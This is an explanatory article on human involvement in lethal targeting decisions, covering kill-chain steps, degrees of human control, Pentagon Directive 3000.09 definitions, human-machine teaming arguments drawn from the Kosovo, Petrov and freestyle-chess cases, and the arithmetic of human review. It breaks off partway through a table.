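# Human involvement in lethal targeting decisions, between direct control and full autonomy

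## The steps of an attack and the degrees of human control

Human involvement in lethal targeting is the part people play in choosing what a weapon attacks and in letting the attack go ahead. It ranges from a soldier finding a target, aiming and firing to someone switching on a machine that does all of this itself. Many weapons fall in between. A person may approve a shot that a computer has prepared, watch over a gun that fires by itself, or launch a missile that nobody can call back. Researchers use the term "human-machine team" when a person and a machine both contribute to the decision. Supporters expect such teams to combine the precision of machines with people's ability to cope with surprises. Whether they do depends a good deal on which part of the attack the person handles and how much time they have for it.

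Machines that fire on their own predate today's artificial intelligence. The US Navy has carried the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that shoots down missiles and aircraft close to a ship, since 1980, according to Horowitz's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). (Michael Horowitz is a University of Pennsylvania professor whose office at the Pentagon rewrote the department's policy on such weapons.) Israel's Harpy, a drone that hunts radar stations, dates from the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026). Since then, software has become able to pick out a vehicle or an aircraft in a camera image, and the war in Ukraine has shown how easily jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. Both developments give armies a reason to let machines carry out more of an attack.

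### Six steps, from finding to checking

American military doctrine splits an attack into six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. A plainer name for the fourth step, "target", is "select".

Finding means noticing that something might be a target. A lookout with binoculars can do it, and so can a radar that flags anything fast and low, or a program that searches hours of drone video. Fixing means establishing where the object is and, as far as possible, what it is. An analyst may compare the image with older photographs, or a computer may match a radar signal against a library of known signals. Tracking means following the object as it moves, using either a camera steered by a person or software that predicts the object's path. Machines have done much of this work for decades with little controversy.

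Selection is the step at which a person or machine decides which object to attack. Any judgement about whether the target is lawful or who is near it must be made at this step or earlier. Engaging the target means firing the weapon and, if necessary, steering it. Assessment then establishes whether the shot hit, whether it hit the right target, and whether a second shot is needed. A person can judge this from the video feed, or a sensor can register that the track has vanished. The noun "engagement" is narrower than "attack" and means one use of a weapon against one target, from selection to impact.

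These steps can overlap. Software that finds forty vehicles and displays the six it rates most suspicious has already done some of the selecting, even though a person makes the final choice. Human control also depends on who starts each step. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report on a new American targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026. Under the new doctrine, AI would start certain steps while a human supervises, whereas the older rules have a human operator start every action. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own. Both statements can be true, since a machine can begin the search and the tracking without choosing what to hit. The doctrine is still unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell which steps AI would start.

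### Five degrees of control

Under **direct control**, a person finds, selects and aims at the target, and steers the weapon if it needs steering. A clear current example is the small first-person-view drone used in the Ukraine war, which a pilot flies through a video headset. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts the typical crew for one such drone hitting one target at three to six people: a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides to strike.

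With **approval**, the machine prepares an attack and waits for a person to authorise it. The Altius, an armed drone made by the American firm Anduril, reportedly works this way in the field. In a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said the drone can recognise and track a possible target by itself, but the operator decides whether to attack or break off.

Under **supervision**, the machine engages targets by itself unless the person watching it stops it. Horowitz writes that a sailor normally controls the Phalanx directly, but can switch on an automatic mode when more threats come in than a person can follow. In that mode, the system engages them faster than any human could. This counts as supervision as long as the operator is still at the console and has time to switch the mode off.

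Under **advance authorisation**, a person makes the decision before launch. They choose either a specific target or a type of target together with an area and a time, and the weapon completes the attack alone. A common example is a homing missile that a pilot fires at a particular enemy aircraft and cannot recall.

Under **full autonomy**, the weapon selects and engages targets once activated, and no person can intervene in time. Ukrainian intelligence places the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, in this class. A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that circles an area before it attacks. Just Security describes the V2U as reportedly able to perceive, select and engage targets using AI, without an operator. The evidence is thin enough that CSIS hedges, calling the V2U fully autonomous but also saying in the same paper that nobody has yet fielded true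 end-to-end autonomy on a drone.

Advance authorisation and full autonomy can overlap, as they do in the Harpy drone. According to Gregory Allen's 2022 CSIS article, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the drone's autonomous mode has it circle a region for up to nine hours until it detects emissions that match an onboard library of enemy radars, then home in on the source and attack. A person has authorised a type of target, a place and a period, but nobody chooses the particular radar. It is reasonable to call this advance authorisation when describing what the person did, and full autonomy when describing what the weapon does afterwards. A missile sent at one chosen aircraft is different because a person selected that specific target.

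### One rocket, three settings

The difference between approval, supervision and full autonomy is easiest to see when the weapon stays the same. Suppose a radar-directed gun guards a base, and a rocket approaches at 300 metres a second. The radar detects it 6 kilometres away, 20 seconds before impact. The computer needs 5 seconds to calculate the rocket's path and landing point before the track appears on the operator's screen. The gun can hit the rocket only within the last 1.5 kilometres, which the rocket enters 15 seconds after detection. (These are round numbers for illustration, not the performance of a real system.) The operator therefore has 10 seconds between seeing the track and the earliest moment the gun can fire.

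When the gun is set to require approval, the screen shows the rocket's track and predicted point of impact, and the gun turns to aim and waits. If the operator authorises the shot within 10 seconds, the gun fires as soon as the rocket is in range. If the operator hesitates or is busy with another track, the gun does not fire and the rocket probably lands.

Under supervision the radar, the computer and the 10 seconds are the same, but the gun will open fire at 1.5 kilometres unless the operator stops it. The base is therefore still protected if the operator is distracted. But if the computer mistakes one of the base's own helicopters for a rocket, a moment's inattention will kill the crew, whereas under approval the gun would not fire. The two settings differ in what happens when the operator does nothing, and so in the kind of mistake that an absent or overloaded operator lets through.

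The same gun becomes fully autonomous if somebody leaves it in automatic mode and walks away from the console. It can also become fully autonomous in that mode with the operator still present, if there is no time to intervene. If the enemy fires from 2 kilometres instead, the rocket is already within 500 metres of the base when the computer finishes its calculation, and the gun shoots at once. The trained operator has a hand over the stop button but sees the track only as the gun fires, so the engagement is fully autonomous by the definition above.

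### The Pentagon's categories and the "loop"

The most widely used official definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. The directive also requires extra senior review for some weapons, but its procedures are used much less widely than its definitions.

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without ...". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a type designed to let operators intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon malfunctions. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended by its makers and users to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific target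 group, but a model of tank does not. It is unclear how far a formation can scatter before it stops counting as a group.

Little of this was new in 2023. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original, compares the two versions line by line in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). The core definitions kept their substance, though "operator" replaced "human". The 2023 version added a definition of "specific target group", which Scharre thinks is the most significant clarification in the document because it marks how much a weapon may do by itself and still count as semi-autonomous.

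Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous therefore depends on who selects its targets. The Department of Defense allowed a semi-autonomous weapon to find, track and identify possible targets, draw the operator's attention to them, rank those already selected, time the shot and home in at the end, provided the operator decides what to engage. Allen's CSIS article gives the example of a hypersonic missile that optimises its own flight path, which has considerable autonomy in the ordinary sense but none of the kind the directive addresses.

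Outside the Pentagon people more often speak of a loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A human is "in" the loop if the machine cannot attack without a human decision, "on" it if the human watches and can interrupt, and "out" of it if neither holds. Just Security match "in the loop" roughly to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones. "Out of the loop" is left for the remaining autonomous weapons. With the five degrees added, the match looks like this:

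| Degree of control | If the person does nothing more | Directive 3000.09 | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | No attack | Outside the directive where the operator guides the munition by hand | In |
| Approval | No attack | Semi-autonomous | In |
| Supervision | The attack goes ahead | Autonomous, operator-supervised | On |
| Advance authorisation of a chosen target | The attack goes ahead | Semi-autonomous | Usually "in" |
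| Advance authorisation of a target type | The attack goes ahead | Autonomous | Out |
| Full autonomy | The attack goes ahead | Autonomous | Out |

"Semi-autonomous" covers weapons whose operator looks at a target and approves the shot at that moment, and also "fire and forget" weapons that go after a target somebody chose earlier. Some of these missiles lock on only after launch, so they have not detected their target when they are fired. The Department of Defense still classes them as semi-autonomous if the crew follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that, when the seeker switches on, the chosen target is the only thing in its field of view. The procedures cannot guarantee this, because in the minutes between launch and impact a targeted warship may turn away and a ferry may sail into its place. An operator approving the shot at that point could notice the change, but a crew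 that had already fired could not. Most people would still describe both weapons as having a human in the loop.

A second complaint about the definitions is that people read them as being about the munition. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the choice of target is moving into the software that gathers sensor feeds and assigns drones to targets, and that the Pentagon should treat such software as an autonomous weapon system in its own right once it can select and engage targets without an operator. The directive's existing wording partly supports them, because it defines a system by what it does, regardless of what it consists of. But the directive also exempts anything that is not a weapon system, and on a narrow reading this could exempt a program that only sends orders to other people's drones. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon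 90 days to update the directive. The department does not appear to have published a replacement by early December, so the 2023 definitions are still the ones to use.

### Two finer scales

Three categories are too few for some purposes. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles, which is now used in research on all kinds of automation. In the version Sheridan published with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in 2000, the computer gives no help at level 1. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at 3 it narrows them to a few, and at 4 it suggests one. At 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 up, the computer acts without consulting the person first. At 7 it always informs the person afterwards, at 8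 only if asked, and at 9 only if its program calls for it. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

For weapons, the scale's added detail is useful at the lower and upper levels. Levels 2 to 4 record how far the computer has narrowed the options before a person sees them, which the word "approval" doesn't show. Levels 7 to 9 describe what the person learns afterwards, which determines whether anyone can stop the second mistaken shot, if not the first. The 2000 version also lets an analyst score information gathering, interpretation, decision and action separately. The gun in the example above, set to approval, might score 10 for tracking and 5 for firing.

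Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and long-standing campaigner against autonomous weapons, proposed a shorter scale for weapons alone in the 2010s. At his first level, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At the second, a program offers a list of targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, the program picks the target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, the person has only a limited time to veto the attack, and at the fifth, the program attacks with no human involvement. The levels resemble Sheridan and Verplank's, but Sharkey ranks them by how much thinking the person does. His most contentious claim is that even the third level is inadequate, because people tend to accept a computer's answer without looking for reasons to doubt it (automation bias). In the Pentagon's terms, a weapon at that level is semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop.

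Neither scale accounts for the delay between decision and impact. A cruise missile launched after a week of careful staff work scores very well on Sharkey's scale, even if vehicles have since driven into the target area.

### The same machine at different levels

A weapon's level of human control can't always be determined from the weapon itself. The Phalanx is one example, and according to Scharre the Aegis system on American warships and the Army's Patriot air-defence missiles also have several modes with differing amounts of autonomy. The Altius differs in that the restraint comes from its makers and users. According to Just Security, it could plausibly count as an autonomous weapon, able to run the whole mission cycle. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", but the firm's chief executive described a practice in which the operator has to consent to each engagement,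 which places the operator "in the loop". The Altius can therefore be assigned three different levels, based on its capability, its marketing or its use.

The official definitions contain the same ambiguity. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets by itself, and semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to engage only targets an operator has selected. A weapon that has the ability, but whose owners intend never to use it, fits both definitions. In war, outsiders may be unable to tell whether such a weapon selected its own targets. A 2021 United Nations report raised the possibility that Libyan government forces had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, to attack retreating fighters with no data link between operator and drone. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer disputes this and states that a human operator carries out the drone's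 strikes. Inspecting the drone would not settle the disagreement, which is about what its users told it to do that day.

This dependence on use is one reason why Horowitz would drop the terms "in", "on" and "out of" the loop. His main objection is that they suggest a person watches over the weapon from moment to moment, which is not true even of ordinary guided missiles. He imagines a missile with an AI-based seeker, fired where no radio link works. A commander has authorised the use of force and an operator launches the missile, but nobody can override it afterwards. He points out that the same is true of the AIM-120 air-to-air missile now in service, which differs only in having a less advanced seeker. The phrase "in the loop" also blurs two decisions, because it can describe both a commander who approves a mission and an operator who later approves a shot. Horowitz would refer instead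 to human judgement over the use of force and to the person responsible for it.

The confusion Horowitz complains of is real, and senior officers share it. Allen, in the CSIS article, quotes an army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements, who in 2021 believed that Pentagon policy required him to keep a person in the decision cycle for every engagement, and a four-star general who believed something close to it. The policy had no such rule and never used the phrase "human in the loop". The 2023 revision deliberately left the phrase out again. Even so, *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from the news site NOTUS, quotes a defence official who said in 2026 that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". Horowitz allows one exception. The American nuclear policy of 2022 promises a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's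 decision on nuclear use, and he finds the phrase awkward but defensible there.

His replacement term, "human judgement", has its own drawback, because it doesn't indicate whether anyone could still have prevented the attack. He applies it to the sailor who switches the Phalanx to automatic, the operator who launches the missile, and a commander who sends out a future pilotless aircraft with orders to shoot down whatever enemy bombers it identifies. The term fits all three because it concerns who answers for the attack. The official standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", also has no agreed definition. Just Security cites a 2016 statement at the United Nations in which the United States defended the vagueness as deliberate, since the right level varies with the circumstances. The loop terms are crude, but they distinguish a weapon that somebody can still stop from one that nobody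 can. In either vocabulary, a description of a weapon is of little use unless it specifies what decision the person makes, when they make it, and what happens if they do nothing.

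## The argument for combining machines and people

In November 2015 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, told a conference in California how the Pentagon hoped to stay ahead of Russia and China now that guided weapons no longer set the United States apart. The "big idea" of his plan, the Third Offset Strategy, was to team people with machines. In the Department of Defense's transcript, *Reagan Defense Forum*, he argues that automated systems run on algorithms "based on old data", while a thinking enemy keeps changing its strategy. He concludes that the machine should help people make better decisions faster.

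Teaming included systems with very different degrees of human control. Work's best example was the F-35 fighter, whose computers merge data from many sensors and display the result in the helmet of the pilot, who then decides what to do. *Centaur Army*, Breaking Defense's report on the speech, includes another example that Work gave journalists afterwards. A pilot turns a few knobs to give orders to four uncrewed wingmen, and one of the orders is to scan a sector and fire if no friendly identification signal comes back. That would make the wingmen autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's definition. Work also listed autonomous weapons among the strategy's five building blocks, and he expected machines to handle cyber attacks, jamming and missiles arriving at Mach 6 because people would be too slow.

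Paul Scharre, a former colleague of Work's at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, supplied most of the reasoning. In *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (2015), he called machine intelligence "brittle". It often beats people at a narrow task but fails badly in conditions that its design or training did not cover. Human intelligence is slower and less exact but robust, meaning that people can adapt when the situation changes or makes no sense. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Scharre concluded that "humans vs. machines" is a false choice, since one system can combine the machine's precision, reliability and speed with the person's robustness and flexibility. He called this "centaur warfighting", after the half-human, half-horse creatures of Greek myth.

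The two lists of strengths do not by themselves show that combining machines and people works better. Researchers say a team has complementarity if it does better than either its human or its machine member would alone. This requires someone to notice when the machine is wrong and still have time to act. Otherwise the team may have the machine's brittleness and the person's slowness. Scharre's comparison is also narrower than the slogan. He assumes a weapon that works lawfully under most conditions, sets ethics and law aside, and asks how much safer the weapon is if a person approves each engagement.

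Two of his premises are now dated. He wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist", but *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut about two years ago. In 2015 he expected machines to stay brittle "barring major advances" in methods such as neural networks. Those methods have since advanced so much that most software for recognising objects in images now uses neural networks. They are still brittle because they depend on what their training covered, but one can no longer assume that a person will cope better with a given surprise.

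### Three jobs for a person

Scharre separates three jobs that people do in an engagement. As an essential operator, a person does something the weapon needs to hit its target, such as steering it. As a moral agent, the person judges whether the attack is justified, for instance whether destroying a radar is worth the likely harm to people nearby. As a fail-safe, the person changes or stops the attack if the weapon goes wrong or the situation changes.

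One person may do all three at once, but a different weapon can separate them. A GPS-guided bomb steers itself, so the crew that drops it is no longer an essential operator. If the bomb has a radio link and the crew can see the target area just before impact, they can still abort the strike if the bomb malfunctions or a school bus pulls up. Without the link, they must make all their judgments before releasing the bomb. Scharre finds similar divisions of labour outside war. A life-support machine keeps a patient alive while people decide whether to continue, and an airliner largely flies itself with pilots ready to take over.

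He expects automation to replace the essential operator more easily than the other two, and the nature of the jobs supports this. Engineers can measure steering by firing the weapon a hundred times on a test range and counting the hits. They can't test moral judgement this way, because two conscientious officers can disagree about whether hitting a radar is worth endangering a church, and no later measurement settles which of them was right. Somebody also has to answer for the decision. The fail-safe is hard to automate because engineers can only build safeguards against failures they have thought of, and the person is there for the others. In C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, software marks off no-fire zones around friendly aircraft, and an operator still approves each shot.

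A human fail-safe is useful even if it does not prevent the first mistaken attack. When a person must approve each engagement, a crew that has seen one go wrong can refuse the next. A fully autonomous weapon with the same fault could keep firing until it ran out of ammunition, and so could every other weapon running the same software. Scharre's worst case is mass fratricide, in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side. He adds that people are harder to hack. A soldier who hears a radio order to attack friendly forces will suspect a trick, whereas a machine has no wider context for checking the order.

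This division of labour has a tension that Scharre mentions only in a footnote. Armies often automate the operator's work because events move too fast for human hands, but the same speed takes away the time a person needs to judge or intervene. A designer who means to automate only the operator's job can therefore end up eliminating all three human roles. Even when there is time, Scharre says, operators are in the loop "in name only" unless they have training and a military culture that expects them to use their judgement.

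### The church in Serbia

Scharre illustrates the three jobs with an episode from the air war over Kosovo. Pietrucha (2015), an American fighter aviator who had reviewed the tape, gave the original account in *Why the Next Fighter Will Be Manned, and the One After That*. On 17 April 1999, two F-15E jets went to destroy a mobile early-warning radar in Serbia. One launched an AGM-130, a weapon with an infrared camera in its nose. An officer aboard the jet steers the weapon by watching the camera's picture. Headquarters had supplied the coordinates.

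As the weapon closed in, the crew could not find the radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and they made out a tower, then decided it belonged to a church. With three seconds left, the weapons officer said he was ditching the weapon and steered it into an empty field several hundred metres away. The tape later showed the outline of a Serbian Orthodox church but nothing anyone could positively identify as a radar.

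The officer was an essential operator because the weapon needed his steering. He and his crewmate also judged that a church was not acceptable to hit, and they acted as a fail-safe when the target was not what they expected. The failure they caught was probably human, since the weapon was flying where headquarters had sent it. A weapon that only flew to its coordinates would have hit the church, but one programmed to attack only if its camera found a radar, and otherwise to crash somewhere empty, might have spared it too. Pietrucha guesses that the crew would likely have ditched the weapon even if the radar had been close to the church, because the consequences of hitting the church outweighed the gain, and that judgement would have been harder to program.

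Pietrucha told the story to argue that future fighters need people on board. But the crew were not aboard the weapon and judged from a video picture, so an operator on the ground might have done the same with a fast enough link. He puts the delay for remotely piloted aircraft at up to three seconds. At the full three seconds, a command sent three seconds before impact would have arrived as the weapon hit. A reply in War on the Rocks, *Yes, Unmanned Combat Aircraft are the Future*, objected that he conflated robots with warfighters and expected uncrewed aircraft to be fully autonomous. The crew's location matters less to the argument for teams than the live picture, the working link and the nine seconds they had.

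Others caught similar mistakes. On a mission that Pietrucha led two weeks later, the crews of four aircraft found a church in their sights and ditched their weapons. The crews of another four in the same strike found a private car and a busload of nuns, and brought their weapons home. But five days before the first church incident, an American crew steering a weapon by camera towards a railway bridge at Grdelica hit a passenger train, killing at least ten people. That crew had much the same arrangement but no time to use it. NATO's commander, Wesley Clark, said the train had appeared on the screen with less than a second to go.

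*Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a more recent strike in which, by contrast, a group of Russian drones attacked Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 entirely outside their operators' control. Their developers had trained them to attack fuel canisters, which were near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its flight path and exploded close to three civilians who were running for shelter, killing them all. The error was in navigation, which is supposed to be a strength of machines. Nobody was in a position to turn the drone away. An operator with a camera link might have done so, or might have been too late, like the crew at Grdelica.

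### Petrov's false alarm

The most famous example of a person overruling a machine is that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty in the bunker that received warnings from the country's new early-warning satellites. The system reported an American missile launch, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He was right, because the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds.

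Scharre asks what an autonomous system would have done in Petrov's place, and answers, "Whatever it was programmed to do." This is a weaker objection to autonomy than it sounds, because a programmer could have written Petrov's reasons into the software, telling it to wait for ground radar and to distrust any report of a very small attack. But nobody had, and Petrov used his general knowledge of how a nuclear war would begin to deal with a fault that the designers had not foreseen. This is a fair example of the robustness that a person can add.

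Petrov's success is weak evidence of how often people catch false alarms. If only one officer in twenty would have dismissed the alarm, there would still have been a 5% chance of Petrov's result, so by the usual statistical standard a single success cannot rule out a success rate that low. The evidence is weaker still because people retell the story for its happy ending. Petrov's scepticism also carried a risk, since an officer who is quick to distrust warnings may dismiss a real attack. Showing that people improve a warning system would require data on how they respond to many alarms, both true and false. One success does prove that a person can correct such a system's error, which refutes the claim that people can add nothing.

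Petrov's situation was also easier than that of many weapon operators in two ways. He had minutes to think, and his job was to report a judgement to people who could still question it.

### Chess as evidence

Unlike the Kosovo and Petrov cases, chess provides a large number of scored games between people, machines and teams of both. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer but chooses the moves. Work told his audience that Deep Blue's victory mattered less than a 2005 tournament in which two amateurs with three personal computers beat "a field of supercomputers and grandmasters". Two days after Work spoke, Scharre (2015) wrote in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* that hybrid teams were the best in chess and would be the best in combat as well.

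The tournament was a "freestyle" event, which allowed any kind of help. The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen of New Hampshire. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398. Some grandmasters in the field were rated about 1,000 points higher. In the final, the pair beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a strong colleague by 2.5 to 1.5. Dobrov's side also had computers, which Work's version leaves out, so both finalists were human-machine teams.

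Earlier rounds give better evidence of how teams fare against machines. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that the two Hydra machines, which ran on special hardware with 16 and 32 processors, were eliminated before the quarter-finals. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reports that six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers. A grandmaster with a weaker computer "completely outclassed" the only remaining machine that played without human intervention.

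Cramton and Stephen explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, divided the analysis between them, and compared the evaluations of different chess programs, mainly Shredder and Fritz. They knew how each program tended to misjudge certain positions. In the deciding game, almost every program recommended a small pawn move, but they moved their queen instead because that disrupted the only plan that made sense for Dobrov. A few moves later Fritz still rated Dobrov's position slightly higher, and they went on to win. Their contribution was largely knowing when to overrule each program, which a weapon operator would also need to know. But they had learned it from long practice with the programs, including hundreds of test games in that opening.

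They also admitted that they got into trouble in complicated positions, which they often could not resolve in the time available, even though each side had an hour plus 15 seconds a move. In a 2016 footnote, Scharre wrote that in games where a player has only 30 to 60 seconds, the person adds nothing to the computer and may introduce errors. He compared fast chess to the work of supervised weapons that defend against a barrage of rockets or missiles. He also expected the time below which people add nothing to rise as computers improved, until they added no value however long they had, which is a large concession because it makes the superiority of chess teams temporary.

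The later freestyle tournaments fit that forecast only roughly, and by June 2007 teams still had an edge over machines playing alone, but not a safe one. A team driven by Hydra won the second tournament, according to ChessBase's *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006). In June 2007, a 32-processor machine playing on its own came first among 112 participants in the qualifying stage of the sixth tournament, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). It finished sixth in the final. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that the winner was Vasik Rajlich, who played with his wife Iweta, a titled player.

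Correspondence chess, in which players may use computers freely and think for days over a move, is today the best place to look for a human contribution. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, the American who won its 32nd world championship, describes how he used to beat opponents by out-researching them. In a 2017 game he played a new move that he had thought of and a computer had confirmed. People and machines had both overlooked it because at first glance it seemed to lose a piece. He writes that since neural-network engines arrived, strong events regularly end without a single win. He suggests that people's main remaining hope may be slow manoeuvring in blocked positions, where a plan can extend further ahead than the engine can search. He once spent 37 moves forcing an opponent to advance one pawn, and the game was still drawn.

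Edwards took the title with two wins and 14 draws. The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) attributes one win to an opponent's clerical error and the other to an opponent who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Only one of the other 120 games in the tournament was won through ordinary play.

So many draws do not establish that people now add nothing. Perfect play probably leads to a draw, so a slightly better team may be unable to turn its advantage into a win. A participant in an online debate, *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, proposed a clearer test: play Edwards's whole set-up against an untouched engine operated by a novice. Nobody in the debate could point to such a match. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of 84 groups of chess studies, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) warn that an experiment may show that people play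 better with a computer's help without showing that the pair plays better than the computer alone. Likewise, showing that a person and a machine together outperform an unaided gunner is not enough to justify keeping a person in the team.

Chess engines still have blind spots. The Spectator Australia describes a game from April 2025 in which the leading engine, Stockfish, missed a "fortress", a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break into and that people readily recognise. Its opponent, another engine called Leela, saw the fortress coming and drew. Shoresh (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, paired Leela with Maia, a program that imitates human players, and found that the pair had high potential to do better than either program alone. A network trained to recognise which of the two had the advantage did this better than a chess expert. A team benefits from members with different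 weaknesses, but it isn't obvious that one of them has to be a person.

Chess is weak evidence for either side of the argument because it differs so much from war. A chess player sees the whole board and the rules never change, so chess should be much easier for machines than a battlefield. The shrinking role of people in chess therefore doesn't show that they are becoming useless in war, and the amateurs' victory in 2005 doesn't show that teams of people and machines would win in war. But such teams would still need what the amateurs had, which was programs whose weaknesses they knew and, on most moves, enough time to check the programs.

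### Are people better judges?

Centaur warfighting assumes that human judgment is worth including. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, questions this assumption in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls anger and fear, and reliably does what he intends. Decades of psychological research show that biases, emotions and physical limits distort people's decisions, especially in danger. Heller concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the laws of war better than soldiers ever have.

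Scharre would accept much of this description. He acknowledges that soldiers kill their own side and civilians by mistake, and that some commit atrocities on purpose. But he argues that people's mistakes tend to stay separate, while a fault in an autonomous weapon can repeat across a whole fleet. Another problem is that Heller mainly compares a soldier with a machine, while the case for teams rests on comparing a machine with the same machine plus a person. Even a biased, tired operator can improve the result by catching errors the machine misses, as long as they don't veto too many of its correct decisions. Heller's evidence does weaken the hope that operators will manage this under fire, but his own conclusion is a forecast about machines, which needs testing as much as any claim about people.

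Heller's second argument is about who decides. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator on unlawful killings, held that a human being should "decide afresh" each time force is used. Heller replies that machines carry out targeting rules and do not decide anything, so the human decision lies with whoever determined what kinds of people and objects the weapon would attack. He would therefore replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification", which moves the check from the attack to the weapon's approval beforehand. An advantage is that people who write rules in an office are not frightened or exhausted, but they cannot see what has since appeared at the coordinates. The F-15E crew had to decide under pressure, and they were the only people in the chain who knew about the church.

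Heller argues similarly about compassion. He says that the laws of war do not depend on it, that stress and anger in combat do far more harm than compassion does good, and that compassion can also lead to bad outcomes. He may be right about soldiers in close combat, but an operator who approves shots from a guarded base has less reason to be afraid. A team could leave the judgments to that operator and give machines the tasks that people do worse when tired. How much this helps depends on the job, since long shifts at a screen are also tiring.

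Ramos (2026) defends human judgement in *We Shot the Wrong People*, which opens with a failure of his own. In August 2009, he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight that lasted twenty-seven. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

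Ramos thinks that AI which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting it make the decision, arguing that AI computes but does not judge. Autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, he writes, where there is little for them to misidentify. On a street in a war zone, a child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers have to infer which from behaviour and context.

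His own story supports the first half of this better than the second. It shows an experienced leader with good information making a bad decision, and a machine that might have helped, which is close to what Work proposed in 2015. It does not show that people interpret an ambiguous street scene more accurately than software does. The difference between computing and judging does not settle that either, because it concerns how a machine reaches its answer, not how often the answer is right. If software one day proved better at telling a frightened child from a bomber, keeping the decision with a worn-out platoon leader would lead to avoidable deaths.

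Ramos has a stronger case on responsibility. He could explain what he had known and why he gave the order, and accept blame for it. Elke Schwarz's *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026) likewise insists that responsibility in war remains human. Heller considers the fear of an "accountability gap" significantly overstated. The responsibility argument requires that some person answer for each attack, and that person could as easily be the commander who sent the weapon out as an operator who approved the shot. But a commander who could not have predicted what the weapon would hit can explain much less about the decision than Ramos could about his.

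## When a person and a machine together make fewer errors

A person who reviews the attacks a machine proposes will stop some mistaken ones but also some valid ones. The value of this review depends on how many of each they stop, and on how much worse it is to hit the wrong target than to let a valid one go.

### The arithmetic of review

Let *p* be the share of the machine's proposals that are wrong. The reviewer stops a share *r* of the wrong proposals and a share *w* of the right ones. Then, as shares of all proposals:

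- wrong strikes that go ahead = *p* × (1 − *r*)
- valid targets lost = (1 − *p*) × *w*

In a hypothetical example, a program proposes 1,000 targets, of which 900 are valid and 100 are wrong. A human reviewer mistakenly rejects 5% of the valid targets, or 45. If the reviewer also recognises 80% of the wrong ones, 20 wrong strikes go ahead. But the reviewer may be relying on the same blurred image as the program, and so make the same mistakes. If they recognise only 20% of the wrong targets, 80 wrong strikes go ahead.

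| Reviewer | Wrong strikes | Valid targets lost | All errors | Break-even factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 | – |
| Stops 80% of wrong proposals | 20 | 45 | 65 | 0.56 |
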